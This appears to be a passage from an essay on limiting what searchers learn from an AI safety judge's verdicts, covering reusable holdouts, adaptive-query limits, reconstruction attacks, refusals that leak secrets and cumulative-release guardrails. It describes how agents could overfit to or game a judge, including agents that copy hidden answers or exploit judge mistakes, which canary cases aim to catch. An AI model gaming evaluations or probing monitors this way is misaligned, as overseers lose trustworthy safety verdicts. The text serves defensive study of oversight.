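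Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, compares an agent's safety rate on the developer's own practice cases with its rate on a hidden set. Suppose the agent behaves safely in 96% of the practice cases. If its rate on the hidden cases is within about one percentage point of that, Thresholdout returns 96%, and the developer learns only that the two rates are close. If the hidden rate is 88%, Thresholdout returns 88% plus a little random noise and deducts one unit from a budget for overfitting. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. Thresholdout also adds noise to the one-point threshold.

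With n hidden cases, Thresholdout can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, as long as fewer than about n² of them reveal overfitting. But the proven guarantee has large constants. By the paper's formula, answering 1,000 queries with an error of at most 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and a limit of ten overfits would require about 17 million hidden cases. If the operator instead gave only pass-or-fail answers and stopped at the tenth fail, counting the possible transcripts shows that about 2,900 cases would give similar accuracy. Thresholdout may do much better in practice than its guarantee.

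Noise without a budget offers little protection. A user who can repeat a query and get fresh noise each time can average the noise away, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) points out. An attacker can also combine different queries. In simulations reported in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018), an attacker asked for counts over various subsets of 100 secret records, and the answers were typically off by about 4. After 1,150 queries, the attacker had recovered more than 95% of the records.

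### Limits on adaptive answers

No practical method can keep answering arbitrary questions accurately forever. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) studies a system that has n random samples from a population and must estimate averages for the whole population. It proves that no efficient system can stay accurate on more than about n³ questions if each can depend on earlier answers. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², which nearly matches what the best efficient methods achieve.

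Both proofs adapt a method for catching film pirates. A company can give each customer a copy with different hidden marks, chosen so that even if several customers mix their copies, the company can still identify one of them from the pirated version. In the proofs, the samples correspond to the customers. The questions treat each possible sample differently, and the pattern of answers reveals one that the system is using. The questioner leaves that sample out of later questions and repeats the process. Once the system has almost no useful samples left, the questioner can easily find a question that the system gets badly wrong.

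These results assume that secure encryption is possible and that each sample is detailed enough to make the number of possible samples very large. They also describe the worst case, in which the questioner already knows the population and the system doesn't. The Ladder and Thresholdout avoid the limit by not giving a fresh estimate for every query.

The table shows how the possible error grows for a test with 10,000 cases. It leaves out constant factors, so only the comparisons between entries are meaningful.

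| Number of queries | All designs fixed in advance | Ordinary scores, reused adaptively | The Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | no useful limit | 0.11 |

The Ladder's guarantee is worse than that of ordinary scoring for a short search and far better for a long one.

### Hiding how the test works

Recent work on AI agents that improve programs has tried the simpler precaution of hiding the test's code. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), agents wrote signal-processing programs with or without access to the scoring code. Access raised scores by an average of 0.093 on the original test, but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal. On a geometry problem with a single fixed goal, access changed the score by less than 1%, presumably because there were no other cases for the agents to neglect.

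Hiding the code does not stop a searcher from learning through the scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that even a single overall score leaks information if developers keep using it to choose between versions or decide when to stop. It recommends a final test that nobody has used. It also notes that a second judge may catch designs that exploit the first judge's mistakes but will miss problems outside the situations both judges use.

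An operator can also test for leaks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes *canary cases*, which no agent can pass honestly. An agent that gets a perfect score must have obtained the answers, so the operator investigates. This method catches an agent that has copied the hidden answers, but not one that has gradually learned what the judge tends to approve.

### When the verdicts are true

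The Ladder and the reusable holdout protect a limited set of test cases. They hide chance features of that set while revealing what is true in general, which is the purpose of the test. Hardt and Ullman describe privacy similarly, as hiding individual records while revealing properties of the whole population.

Differential privacy does not stop a searcher from learning true facts from an accurate predictor. If a judge's test were so large that its results were always correct, differential privacy would require almost no noise. A searcher could still find the safest of a million designs with 20 comparisons, provided the design choices affect risk separately. The searcher would not be overfitting, but the leakage would be as large as it was without differential privacy.

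The operator could hide the judge's true verdicts only by making it give some wrong answers. If the judge reversed each verdict with probability 0.25, any particular sequence of k verdicts would have a probability of at most 0.75ᵏ, so the verdicts could multiply the searcher's chance of success by at most (2 × 0.75)ᵏ = 1.5ᵏ. For ten verdicts, this lowers the limit from 1,024 to about 58. But about a quarter of the designs the judge considers unsafe would pass, so the operator could no longer rely on it to block them.

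Some of the protection carries over. If a predictor's training were differentially private, its verdicts would reveal little about any one record in its training data, such as a report on a particular accident. If its mistakes varied randomly from one training run to the next, counting transcripts would bound a searcher's ability to find them, as it does for unlucky test cases. Counting transcripts would not help with mistakes that recur in every run, for instance because the data contain nothing about a certain kind of agent.

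### Refusals that reveal information

An operator may want the judge to refuse some questions. Database researchers have found that a refusal can also reveal a secret. Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing*, on a 2005 paper by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, gives an example with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the system refuses because the answer would reveal one of the numbers. The answer would do so only if all three numbers were 5, so the refusal reveals them all.

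Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's solution is a *simulatable* auditor, which decides whether to refuse using only the new question and the previous questions and answers, not the secret data. Since the user could have worked out the refusal in advance, they learn nothing new from it. However, the system refuses more often. In the example, it would have to refuse the second question whatever the numbers were, because they might all be 5. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes calculating exactly what each refusal reveals and using this in later decisions.

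A refusal gives a safety judge a third possible answer, so ten answers could form 3¹⁰ = 59,049 transcripts instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the judge refused to assess designs close to its threshold, each refusal would show the searcher where the threshold was. If it refused to discuss a design because the design was too powerful, that would be a strong sign that the design was worth building. By contrast, a rule such as "no more than three designs that differ in a single setting" depends only on what the searcher has submitted, so enforcing it reveals nothing about the judge.

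### Judging the whole sequence

A query budget treats all questions alike, although a series of verdicts on household robots is presumably less dangerous than one on agents that can copy themselves. LawZero's guardrail could in principle distinguish the two, because Bengio and colleagues designed it to estimate the harm that releasing an answer would cause. For a verdict, it would need to estimate what the searcher is likely to do after learning that a design passed.

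The answer depends on what the searcher already knows, and a stateless predictor has no record of that, so the scaffold would have to store every design and verdict and include them in each new query. People could inspect that record.

The guardrail would also need to account for the verdicts it has already released. Suppose it allows any release that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.1. Fifty releases, each just under the limit, could raise the log-odds by almost 5, which multiplies the odds by nearly 150. A risk of one in 100,000 would become about one in 700. To prevent this, the guardrail could compare releasing the next verdict with never having released any.

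Refusals could also leak information. If the guardrail blocked only passes that were dangerous to release, the searcher could infer from a refusal that the design had passed. To avoid this, the scaffold could have the predictor estimate the consequences of releasing each verdict before the judge assesses the design. The scaffold would refuse if releasing either verdict would be too risky, so the refusal would not depend on the actual verdict. The searcher could still infer that the predictor had rated the topic as dangerous.

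This is probably the most promising way to limit leakage without restricting harmless research, but it relies on a difficult forecast. The predictor would have to detect that separate queries belong to one search, even if the searcher used several accounts or mixed in irrelevant designs. LawZero has not shown that a predictor can do this.

### The cost to safety researchers

People trying to build safe agents also learn from verdicts. In *EdgeBench*, agents kept improving over at least 12 hours of work and feedback, and those that retained their experience did better than those that repeatedly started over. A rule that forced researchers to work in isolated batches, or to discard what they had learned, would probably slow them down similarly.

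An operator who assumed that p was one in a billion and accepted a risk of one in ten thousand could allow only 16 verdicts. But if a design has 20 choices that interact in two groups of ten, finding the safest combination takes 2,046 comparisons. A budget large enough for that search would be too large for the counting bound to guarantee much.

The operator could give larger query budgets to researchers it has vetted, keep a full record of their queries, and check the final design with a test not used for earlier queries. This would make false passes easier to catch and anonymous searches harder. It would not limit what the researchers learn, so the operator would have to trust them with the results and rely on them not to share their transcripts.
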